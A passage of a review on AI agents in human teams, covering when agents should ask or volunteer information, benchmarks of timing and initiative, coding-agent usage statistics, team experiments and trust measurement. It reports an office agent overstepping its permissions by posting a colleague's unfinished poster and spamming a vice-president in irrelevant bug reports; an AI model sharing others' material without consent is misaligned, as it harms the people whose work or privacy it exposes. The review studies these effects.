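An exact solution has to consider all the tasks together, and the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the total cost from single tasks and pairs, which are small enough to solve exactly. First they calculate the cost V_i of each task if it had the person to itself. Then they calculate the cost V_ij of each pair of tasks that share the person. The difference is the price of sharing:

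Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

The estimated loss for the whole group is the sum of the losses assigned to each individual and each pair. In each period, the policy compares plans for who searches, who works, who asks and whose question the person answers. It chooses the plan with the lowest immediate loss plus estimated future loss.

Comparing tasks in pairs can be enough to calculate the total loss from waiting. Suppose none of the three agents can find its answer by searching and none has other work left. In each pair, the less urgent task waits one extra period, so the losses are 1 for fish and menus, 0.5 for fish and rota, and 0.5 for menus and rota, for a total of 2. The total is the same if the cook answers all three in order of urgency, because the menus wait one extra period for a loss of 1, and the rota waits two for a loss of 0.5 each. When searches can still succeed, the estimate for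 three or more tasks may be slightly off, because whether two agents delay each other can depend on what a third one finds.

In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking in order of urgency, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

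These rules are easy to beat, however. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that makes the same calculation for each task separately and ignores sharing. It came within 1.24% of the optimum, so most of the savings come from weighing searches against questions sensibly. The pairwise adjustments for sharing add only about 1% on average, but they matter more when the person is busier. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy saved 12% compared with the policy that ignored sharing.

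The researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol make simulated purchases, with four agents each choosing a supplier. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two others in one of them. Its clearest advantage over the policy that ignored sharing was 11%, in a setting where the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive. That result comes from only ten groups of tasks and varied widely between them, but is close to the 9% the model predicts. A script played the person, so the study didn't measure how annoying the questions were.

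The method also needs good estimates of how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed. When the estimates were wrong, the average gap from the optimum stayed below 1%, but in one case it reached 10%. The model also assumes that a person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in any other, which may not be true. Someone who checks in for ten minutes after lunch can answer five questions in a row, so agents should have their questions ready by then.

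When a person's preferences change, the model's most important simplification is its assumption that every successful search yields a correct answer. An agent that looks up portion sizes may find the cook's note from March asking for forty, although the cook has since changed their mind. If three notes in ten are out of date, a search with a 0.30 chance of finding a note has only a 0.21 chance of finding the right answer. The agent can't tell which notes are outdated, so it may stop searching and never ask. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the model to include wrong records and the effort of redoing work. Asking would then probably be the better choice more often.

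## Do current agents ask and speak up at the right moments?

Even a message that is worth an interruption can come at a bad time. Suppose two cooks are planning next week's menu in a group chat, and the agent knows that the fishmonger is closed on Monday. One cook complains about last week's fish pie. Ten minutes later, they start choosing a day for the next one. The closure is relevant from the complaint onwards, but the cooks have no use for it until they choose the day. An agent that weighed speaking now against waiting would wait until then.

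An agent can also fail to notice something worth saying, or ask so often that people stop answering. Separate studies have measured whether agents speak up, when they do so, and how often they stop to ask.

### When to join a group chat

*When Should AI Chime In?* presents PITCH, a test of timing alone. Its data come from 89 people who chatted by text in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes, either about a research topic or to plan a trip or event. Afterwards, they reread the chat and wrote messages with facts that could have helped, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes. Each group member then marked the best turn and the range of acceptable turns for each message, or said that it didn't belong anywhere. They could revise their choices after seeing everyone else's. The 35 chats produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgements, only 44 of which rejected the message.

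The researchers then had 15 models place the same messages, after removing phrases that gave away where a message belonged. In the live version, a model sees the chat one turn at a time and decides at each turn whether to send the message, and its first yes is final. In an easier version, it can look five turns ahead, and in the easiest, it sees the whole transcript before picking a turn. People who hadn't been in the chats also tried the live version.

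| Who placed the message | Hit someone's ideal turn | Fell in someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models looking five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Outside people deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice of turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When models decided live, nearly all their mistakes were sending the message too early. They sent it before anyone's acceptable range had begun in 46.4% of cases, and after everyone's had ended in only 1.0%. On average, the live models placed messages about a quarter of the way through a chat, while participants placed them about halfway through.

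Some of this haste comes from the test's rule that the first yes is final, so a single wrong yes is enough to make a model speak too early. If a message becomes welcome after 20 turns, and a model has a 3% chance of wrongly saying yes at each turn before that, the chance that it speaks too early is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Outside people made the same mistake in 39.7% of their placements.

People may not be better at this than models. The outside people's 4.7-point lead in hitting an ideal turn could be due to chance, whether they made 192 placements or 331 (the paper gives both numbers). The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, hit an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, more often than the people did.

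### Relevance and waiting

The models' reasoning may also explain why they send messages too soon. The researchers had a language model classify the reasons that 13 of the models gave for sending a message. In 92.8% of cases, the only reason was that the message was relevant. In 7.0%, the reason was that it was the right moment, and in 0.14%, the reasoning included the option of waiting.

This matters because a message becomes relevant as soon as its topic comes up, and it usually stays relevant for a while. A model that checks only for relevance will therefore mention the fishmonger when the cook complains about the pie. It chooses between speaking now and staying silent, without considering speaking later, which was often the best option in the broken oven example. Judging relevance better wouldn't solve this, and could even make a model speak sooner, because it would spot the connection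 earlier.

The 0.14% probably understates how often models consider waiting. The researchers classified only decisions to speak, so the count misses turns where a model considered waiting and then waited. But a model that held a message back for a better moment should have said so when that moment came, and few did. The prompt also gave models only the choice of whether to insert the message now, without mentioning that a later turn might be better. The researchers haven't yet tested whether a different prompt would help.

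A short delay is not enough to fix the timing. Looking five turns ahead raised the share of ideal placements by only 3.4 percentage points, and live models that were early were off by 15 turns on average.

### When the group disagrees

Participants themselves often disagreed about the best moment. All members of a group chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages. The gap between the earliest and latest choice was typically two turns, but for one message in ten it was at least 19. Even after seeing the others' choices, people kept their original ideal turn in 85% of the judgements they revisited.

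They agreed more about which turns were acceptable. For 77% of messages, at least one turn suited everybody, and the shared range was typically three turns long. Agreement was easiest when a message answered a direct question, such as what a bus ticket costs. It was harder when a message fitted in two places, as when one group had a snack suggestion that suited both the first mention of food and a much later return to the subject.

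An agent in a group therefore often has few placements that suit everyone, and for almost a quarter of messages it has none. It is fairer to judge a placement by how many people it satisfies. On average, a participant's own choice was acceptable to 76% of the rest of the group. Models with the whole transcript matched that, at 77%, but live models reached only 34%.

Participants also had the whole transcript, so the live models were being compared with people who had hindsight. No one received these messages during the chat, when a well-placed fact might have changed what people said next. Participants judged each message separately, but someone who welcomes one interruption may resent a third.

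### Asking too late

When an agent needs information from a person, it is more likely to ask late than early. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They gave agents 84 tasks with a detail missing from the instructions and supplied the detail at fixed points during the work. The table shows, for one set of short tasks, how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

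| When the agent got the missing detail | Detail about the goal | Detail about which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so 10% of the work means the first or second action. If a cook asks an agent to organise food for a party, the agent should ask almost immediately whether the meal is a buffet or sit-down. It can ask for the guest list a little later. Near the end, a correction may do more harm than good, because the agent has to undo work and may fail to.

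Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether to ask, in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the time GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value.

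All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. A program played the user, the table comes from different tasks than the 300 sessions, and some types of missing detail had very few cases. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broader finding that questions about the goal need to come first.

### Whether an agent speaks up at all

An agent can't time a question well if it never notices that something is missing. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models notice missing information, as part of the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork.

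Each model first does a task alone with all the facts. If it fails, the task doesn't count towards its score, so a low score probably doesn't mean the work was too hard. The model then does the task in a team where everyone behaves well, and three more times in a team where a scripted teammate causes a problem. This teammate has a fixed set of lines, and other language models choose the next line by classifying what the tested model just wrote. A program checks the final result.

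In the tasks on sharing and seeking information, a teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realise that it matters. The five leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, passed 30%. In one task, a team must choose where to land a damaged jet. The ground liaison favours a site called Bravo and has a report that its runway is flooded, but mentions the report only if someone asks about Bravo. Kimi K3.1 Pro agreed to Bravo without asking in all six of its runs, while Gemini 4 Argon asked and chose the safe site in all six of its own.

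The tasks on taking initiative involve a need that nobody has been assigned to meet. The leading models passed 73% of these tests on average and the open-weight models 16%, but scores varied within each group. Among the leading models, GPT-6 Astra passed 87% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 54%, close to the 52% passed by the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Strong models miss different things. In one task, the model schedules operations at a clinic where anyone allergic to latex has to go first, but a colleague has scheduled such a patient fourth. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the colleague's list and got the order changed, while GPT-6 Astra never opened the list. In another task, a supplier announces that prices will rise on Monday. Astra found an absent colleague's £18,640 order and placed it before the increase. Opus read the notice four times but protected only its own orders from the increase.

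Most of these failures happened because the model didn't notice the need. In a closer study of six models, this was true of 88 of 91 failures. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of these models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day but only 72% on a busy one, so a kitchen agent may be most likely to miss something during the lunch rush. A rule for weighing a message against the interruption it causes can't help if the agent hasn't noticed anything to send a message about.

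Higher reasoning effort helps most models, but not all. It raised the initiative score by 8 points on average across six models, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro's score dropped from 52% to 27%. At higher effort, Kimi wrote more but used its tools less, 54 times per run instead of 89, so it read less of the shared workspace where the problem could be found.

The main limitation is that the teammates were simulated, one by a script and the rest by small language models. A real liaison might mention a flooded runway without being asked, or get annoyed at being questioned. The score also has no penalty for unnecessary messages, so an agent could do well by asking everyone about everything.

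### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for real work. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons for each.

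| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
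| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 5% figure for users who changed the requirements doesn't show how often people change their minds, because someone can let the agent finish and then ask for something different, which wouldn't count as an interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides another estimate from almost 18,000 sessions that developers chose to make public. A language model judged that the user changed the goal partway through in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, and in 8.0% of the others.

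People also supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more corrections.

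The approval figures come from a time when users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, an automated check would replace these requests by default in new sessions on most plans.

Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, which could mean that it recognises when it is unsure. But Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, where it proposes a plan before starting, may affect the results. Anthropic was studying its own product. Claude classified the sessions, and the researchers could not check the conversations by hand because of privacy rules.

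An outside study by Baumann and colleagues found less favorable results. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. People also objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46% of prompts. The two studies may count questions differently, since Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a special question tool, which would leave out questions at the end of ordinary replies. Their users were also early adopters working on public code, and 16% of sessions came from the company that makes the recording software.

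Not all of those objections arose because the agent failed to ask a question. Asking wouldn't have prevented an ordinary bug, though it might have revealed a requirement the person hadn't mentioned.

Some evidence suggests that people want a say after an agent has planned and before it acts, so that looks like a good time to ask. Anthropic reports that people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, the step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all the agent's tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of those interruptions may be rejected plans. Still, both results fit with what Gulati and colleagues found about goals.

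### Timing, willingness and frequency

| Study | What it measures | Who the teammates were | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Should AI Chime In?* | Timing of a message that someone else wrote | People, judging afterwards | Whether the agent would have found anything to say |
| Wu and colleagues | Willingness to ask and to act unprompted | A script and language models | The burden of needless messages |
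| Anthropic | Frequency of questions and interruptions | People at work | Whether the questions were useful or well timed |

"Willingness" is a loose term for the second measure, since most failures to take initiative came from not noticing the need.

An agent that does well on one measure may do badly on the others. One that questioned the cook throughout the lunch rush would score high on frequency and might pass every test of willingness, but its timing would be terrible. One that asked a single question before the rush would seem reluctant if we only counted questions, even if it needed only one.

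The five leading models that did so well at seeking information weren't in PITCH, which tested earlier models from the same companies. GPT-6 Astra is good at spotting a colleague's forgotten order, but PITCH doesn't show whether it would wait for the right moment to mention the fishmonger.

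## What happens to a team when an agent volunteers information?

An agent can speak at a good moment and still change the team in ways nobody wanted. Suppose it tells two cooks planning a menu that the fishmonger is closed on Monday. This saves them a wasted trip, but they may also start asking the agent questions instead of each other, or stop checking opening hours because they assume the agent will. A test that scores only the message misses both effects. Some experiments vary how an agent communicates and measure the whole team, but their results conflict.

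### A program in a drone crew

From 2015 onwards, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke and their colleagues published some of the earliest of these experiments, in which a program joined the three-member crew of a simulated drone. The crew members typed messages to each other while they photographed targets on the ground. The navigator knew the route and the height and speed limits, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer knew what height and speed a good picture needed.

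In this crew, pushing information is quicker than pulling it. If the navigator volunteers a height limit, the pilot gets it in one message. Asking for it takes two messages, a question and a reply, and the pilot must first suspect that there is a limit.

The researchers compared ten crews that had a synthetic pilot, ten that had an untrained human pilot and ten that had a trained experimenter as pilot. Crews with the synthetic pilot matched the untrained human crews on overall score but photographed targets less efficiently. Crews with the trained pilot, who passed on information at the right moments, did best. Crews with the synthetic pilot also volunteered less information than all-human crews, and crews that volunteered more tended to understand the situation better and perform better.

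That last result is a correlation. Crews that understand the job well may volunteer more information because they know what their teammates need, so a synthetic pilot that volunteered more might not have helped.

### Well liked, but slower to improve

Rui Zhang tested this more directly in experiments at Clemson University, reported in 2023. One experiment compared an agent that volunteered information with an agent that didn't. People thought the proactive agent performed better and were more satisfied with it, but teams with the other agent improved more as they gained experience.

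A team can improve more than another and still perform worse. A pair that goes from 10 soups to 16 improves twice as much as a pair that goes from 14 to 17, but still makes fewer soups. This is compatible with Zhang's interpretation that proactive messages help at the start, while the team is working out who does what, and that the agent can go quiet once the team has a routine.

Another of Zhang's experiments compared an agent that used words with one that communicated without them. Words helped people keep track of what was happening but didn't affect trust. The agent that used words did better in teams of one person and two agents than in teams of two people and one agent, while the reverse was true of the wordless agent. Perhaps two people already talk to each other, and an agent's messages compete with theirs.

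### When messages slowed the kitchen down

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people make burgers with an agent in a version of *Overcooked*. Each person played under one of four conditions: both the person and the agent could send messages, only the person could, only the agent could, or neither could. Everyone played with two agents, one that tried to infer what they were thinking and one that didn't. Teams scored lowest when messages went both ways.

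Most participants said messages added to their workload, and they tended to overlook them. They judged what the agent was doing mainly by watching it move. When the agent tried to infer their thoughts, this had no significant effect on the score, but people understood the agent better and felt that it understood them.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that newer ones have long since surpassed. A better model would presumably write more useful messages, but it couldn't do much about the time a person loses to reading and typing, during which burgers can burn.

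The result is also weaker evidence against volunteering information than it seems. If unrequested messages were the problem, teams should have done badly even when only the agent could write, but their performance dropped when both the agent and the person could.

### Facts for baseball forecasters

The strongest evidence in favour of volunteering information comes from a trial in which people only had to talk. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, recruited baseball fans online and put them in chat groups of four or five. The groups forecast 34 Major League games over five evenings in August, with four and a half minutes for each game. For some games they predicted the winner and the margin, and for the others whether the two teams' combined runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line.

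For each question, half the groups had an agent called Scout. It followed the chat, looked for gaps in what the group knew, searched the web and posted short facts with their sources. It posted immediately when someone expressed a specific uncertainty, and otherwise waited a while after its last message. The researchers switched which groups had Scout after every question, so they could compare each group with and without it.

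Software estimated each group's forecast from its messages and placed it on a scale from −2 (a clear win for one team) to 2 (a clear win for the other). The average error on winners fell by 0.22 points, or 25%, with Scout. The share of groups that picked the right winner rose from 60.0% to 76.4%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.050). Scout made no significant difference on run totals.

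In one chat, a group doubted the San Francisco Giants because of their pitching. Scout mentioned that the Giants' pitcher had done well lately, and the group's preference for the Boston Red Sox weakened until the group predicted they would win by only one or two runs. The Red Sox won by two. Scout's fact favoured the losing team, but it seems to have moved the group towards the right margin.

Schumann and colleagues suggest that Scout didn't help with run totals because the participants were so bad at predicting them. Another possible explanation is that the bookmakers' line already reflects most of what is publicly known about a game, so facts from the web give a group little help in beating it. On the winner question, which had no such line, a group could improve just by learning who the favourite was, because the researchers deliberately included games with a strong favourite.

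These results call for caution, partly because three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, which makes the chat platform. When they analysed both kinds of question together, the difference between winners and totals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), and so did the effect on winners (p = 0.073). The groups without Scout had no agent at all, so the trial can't separate the benefit of volunteering facts from that of having someone search the web. An agent that only answered questions might have done as well.

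Schumann and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 2024, that did use an agent of that kind. Groups picked players for a fantasy baseball team and could ask an "Infobot" for statistics. With the Infobot, group members contributed more equally, and 85% of participants said its information made their decisions stronger. The study didn't properly test whether the decisions were better.

### What happens between the people

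Scout took little away from the human conversation, since people sent 0.66 messages a minute with or without it. It wrote 18% of the messages, about what one member of a group that size would contribute. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a paper that Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine released in July 2026, the agent talked much more.

Students had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers up a mountain to a stranded climber, with a storm on the way. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students each, and the other 16 had two students and an AI that played a fellow student called Clever Lamarr. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI was the most talkative member of every group it joined, but its messages contained less new information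 than the students'.

The researchers used software to score how much each person's messages picked up on what others had said (responsivity) and how much others picked up on theirs (social impact).

| Average per student | Three students | Two students and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| Social impact | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Sense of belonging | 5.27 | 4.58 |

The difference in belonging was only borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Students in groups with the AI were also less likely to feel that everyone had an equal say, and that difference was clearer. The more the AI talked, the less valued students felt (a correlation of −0.52, from 16 groups). The researchers found no sign that the gap widened during the discussion, so it seems to have been there from the start.

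The students were less attentive to each other, though their messages contained about as much new information as those in the all-human groups. They took up the AI's points as readily as it took up theirs.

The main problem with the comparison is that the groups had different numbers of students. A student in an all-human group had two other students to respond to, while a student working with the AI had one. Some of the drop could have come from having one fewer student in the group, even without the AI. A comparison with pairs of students and no AI would have shown whether it did.

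The management consultant Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the researchers tested only one setup, a small Gemini model with a fixed personality, in groups of people who had never met. They didn't vary how much it talked, so they can't show that its talking caused the students to feel less valued. The study also lacks a strong measure of how good the decisions were. The baseball agent and Clever Lamarr may therefore have had the same two effects, better-informed decisions and weaker ties, with only one of them measured in each study.

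*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found that an AI teammate didn't significantly change how much students wrote. The median was 10 messages without it, 12 with a supportive AI and 11 with one that argued. The students also shared the conversation about equally in all three cases. But these measures don't show whether the students were talking to each other or to the AI. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), where several people and several AI agents discussed ethical problems together, people often addressed their questions and criticisms to the agents instead of each other. They also felt less pressure to speak, because the discussion went on without them.

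Agents can also influence what people talk about. In two randomised experiments, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, 2026) found that exposure to an AI affected the language people used with each other, what they paid attention to and how close they felt. Teams talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned. If the kitchen agent brings up the fishmonger, the cooks may spend the next five minutes discussing fish and forget the soup.

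The effect on closeness wasn't always in the same direction. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* reports that people felt closest when the AI was unhelpful and sounded like a robot. Its proposed explanation is that people can treat an unhelpful AI as an outsider more easily when it sounds robotic than when it sounds human. Clever Lamarr's student persona may have been part of the problem.

### Five weeks with the same agent

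The Irvine researchers then ran a longer study, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), in which 17 student teams met an agent called Alex Ivy for about ten minutes a week over five weeks. This time the software limited the agent to roughly 30% of the turns. The agent spoke in response to triggers such as a quick agreement or a member going quiet. It challenged nine of the teams with what-if questions, while in the other eight it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions that others had ignored.

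Students rated the supportive agent less helpful in every session. At first, they also thought their teams combined ideas and dealt with disagreements less well than teams with the challenging agent did, but by the end they thought their teams did this better. If that is right, running a single session or asking people which agent they find useful can lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better for a team. In Zhang's study, people also preferred the agent whose teams improved less.

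The evidence for the reversal is weak, though. The researchers relaxed both agents' instructions after the first session, which may have helped the supportive one more. They left out the third session because of a technical fault, and they measured collaboration by averaging three survey questions whose answers didn't agree closely. Because every team had an agent, the study also can't show whether the negative social effect they had reported in July fades with time.

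### An agent in the office

The teams described above were created for experiments. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, studied an agent that joined more than 20 existing teams at a large technology company for five months. "Team Agent" had its own account and read the team's chats, documents and bug reports. It could act without being asked, for example by filing a bug, booking a meeting or sending a private message. It produced over 11,000 responses.

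The authors all work at Google, and some of them built the agent. Separate researchers interviewed 17 users and showed the developers only anonymous quotations. The researchers chose people with good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often.

Some of what the agent volunteered was welcome. It asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread, and it found a fault by a route that one user thought no human would have tried. It also succeeded when responding to a request. A team leader asked for an example of a good design document, and the agent found one that had been lost in the chat for a month, which the leader then approved.

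The agent also shared things too early. One employee had an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the employee said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted the link. The employee responded, "No, no, no. It's not ready."

The agent had permission to open the file and took that as permission to share it. The rule for deciding when to speak, as applied to the broken oven, wouldn't have stopped it, because that rule counts only the loss to the person who receives the message. Here the loss fell on someone else. The rule needs another term:

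speak if benefit to the listener > interruption cost + P(the owner objects) × loss to the owner

Suppose satisfying the colleague's curiosity is worth 1 point, reading the message subtracts 0.1, and there is a 30% chance that the owner objects, which would subtract 10. The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.1 points, which is more than the 1 point gained, so the agent should keep quiet or ask the owner privately.

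The developers had already barred the agent from sharing anything from a private conversation in the group chat. Some users found the agent less useful as a result. One compared it with a good program manager, who uses what they hear in confidence to guide their work with the group without repeating it. Another worried that the agent might carry what it learned in a group of 20 people into one of 1,500. Some teams moved their hiring discussions to places where the agent couldn't read them.

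Much of what the agent volunteered was wrong or useless because it didn't know what stage the work had reached. It treated every file as current, so it mistook successive drafts for contradictions and demanded corrections in comments. Developers on one team lost part of a morning to these comments. The agent also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports that didn't concern an executive. An agent that quotes an abandoned draft makes the same kind of mistake as an assistant that applies a cook's note from March in May.

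Even the agent's smallest signals could do harm by changing what people did next. When somebody asked for help in the chat, the agent sometimes reacted to the thread. One user said that colleagues then "assume someone is handling it", when the agent wasn't helping. Suppose a cook calls for help with a jammed mixer, and each of four colleagues has a 40% chance of coming. The chance that at least one comes is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If a thumbs-up from the agent lowers each colleague's chance to 10%, that chance drops to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

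### Why the results conflict

Time pressure doesn't explain all of these results. It may explain the poor ones in *Overcooked*, where messages take time away from cooking. But the drone crews were also busy, and those that volunteered more information did better. The students working on the mountain rescue had 18 minutes and nothing else to do, yet they gave each other less attention.

Who has the missing facts explains more.

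| Setting | Time pressure | Did messages bring facts that others lacked? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crew | High | Yes, each role had its own | More pushing went with better performance |
| Burger kitchen | High | Few, since partners could watch each other | Two-way messages lowered the score |
| Baseball winners | Moderate | Yes, from the web | Smaller errors |
| Baseball run totals | Moderate | Yes, but the betting line probably reflected them | No clear effect |
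| Mountain rescue | Low | Less than the students' own messages did | Students responded to each other less |

The two baseball rows are the most useful comparison because the people, the agent and the time limit were the same and only the question changed. The other rows differ in so many ways that the pattern could be a coincidence. In the office study, the poster's owner minded because nobody else in the team had seen it, so having a fact others lack isn't enough reason for an agent to share it.

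The stage of the work also matters. Zhang's teams seem to have needed volunteered information mostly at the beginning, but the office agent caused harm by treating early ideas as finished. In PITCH, the test of timing in group chats, the models' main mistake was also speaking too soon.

Sharing information early can make people less honest. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a firm with two workers who have interests of their own. Each worker knows the conditions in their own area, and an assistant knows how the whole project is doing. If an assistant tells two cooks that Saturday is fully booked and then asks each how much help they need, both know that a high number will sound reasonable, and they may exaggerate. If it asks first and shares the bookings afterwards, they know less about what will sound reasonable. In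 the model, sharing information after the workers report can keep them truthful when sharing it earlier would not. But when the workers and the firm want roughly the same thing, telling everyone everything at the start achieves most of the possible gain.

Finally, messages that need an answer take more time. Suppose the agent sends six messages in a four-minute round, and each takes three seconds to read and twelve more to answer. Reading them all takes 18 seconds, or about 8% of the round. Reading and answering them all takes 90 seconds, or about 38%. This would explain why two-way messages hurt the burger teams when one-way messages didn't, though participants tended to ignore messages, so few probably answered them all. Scout's facts needed no answer, so a group could use them or carry on without them.

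In the office, the agent often interrupted a lively discussion to suggest that two people book a meeting. One user pointed out that someone then had to turn down a meeting with a colleague, even though neither of them had asked for it. If the agent tells two cooks that the fishmonger is closed on Monday, they can just nod, but if it adds "Shall I set up a call to discuss alternatives?", they both have to deal with the agent before they can get back to the menu.

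## What makes people trust an AI teammate, and is the trust warranted?

Two cooks come to rely on an agent when they stop checking the fishmonger's opening hours because it usually mentions closures. This saves them time if the agent is nearly always right, but they will make wasted trips if it misses one closure in three. Their trust is calibrated if it matches the agent's reliability, so checking calibration means measuring both, and trust is harder to measure.

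### Asking people and watching them

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) asked people four questions: how predictable the robot is, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. The average answer gives a trust score from 1 to 7.

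Another way to judge trust is to watch what people do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists several signs of trust. People may hand over a task they could do themselves, follow the machine's recommendations, or leave it running without overriding it.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both how much people said they trusted a machine and how much they used it. People who reported more trust didn't necessarily use the machine more. When experimenters made a machine more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. A study that measures only reported trust could therefore overestimate how much people's behaviour will change.

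Ranes and colleagues saw the same gap among 17 military aviators who handled four simulated flight tasks at once with optional automation. Neither the aviators' general attitude to technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the study did find that aviators were more likely to follow the system's prompts when their mental workload was high, and that they handed over some kinds of task far more readily than others.

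When people decide whether to rely on an agent, they also consider how well they would do the job themselves. Suppose a cook thinks the agent portions fish correctly 80% of the time. When the kitchen is quiet, the cook gets it right 95% of the time and does it alone. During the lunch rush, the cook's own accuracy drops to 70%, so they give the job to the agent, even though their trust in it hasn't changed. Similarly, people who let a coding agent act without approving each step may trust it, or they may just be tired of approving things.

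It may also matter when researchers ask people about their trust. Hartzler and co-workers describe an experiment in which people rated their trust during the task, and these ratings did match how often they checked or rejected the machine's output. The wording of the questions may be a problem too. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines existing questionnaires because they were designed with either human colleagues or simple automation in mind and may miss what is particular to teams of people and machines.

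### What raises and lowers trust

How well an agent performs is the best-supported influence on people's trust in it. Patton and Wickens found this effect across the experiments they reviewed, and it also appeared in step-by-step trust ratings that Chen and colleagues collected from 222 people. Trust rose when people saw a robot succeed and fell when they saw it fail, and it fell further if it had been high before the failure.

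In real teamwork, the link between performance and trust is harder to interpret. In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied drone crews in which a hidden person played the autonomous member. Low-performing crews trusted this teammate less than other crews did, but their low trust could have been a cause or a result of their poor performance. Trust also declined over time in every group, including the high performers, so good performance wasn't enough to maintain it.

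Most other findings come from only one or two experiments. In *My colleague is an AI!*, Georganta asked 127 people to imagine a new teammate. They felt less emotional trust in an AI than in a person, but their trust based on competence and how they said they would act didn't differ between the two. Georganta's later study of three-member teams, *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), found that seeing a teammate as trustworthy and similar to oneself increased trust, whether or not the team included an AI. Ethics may matter too. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, unethical actions by a supposed AI affected nearly every measure of trust.

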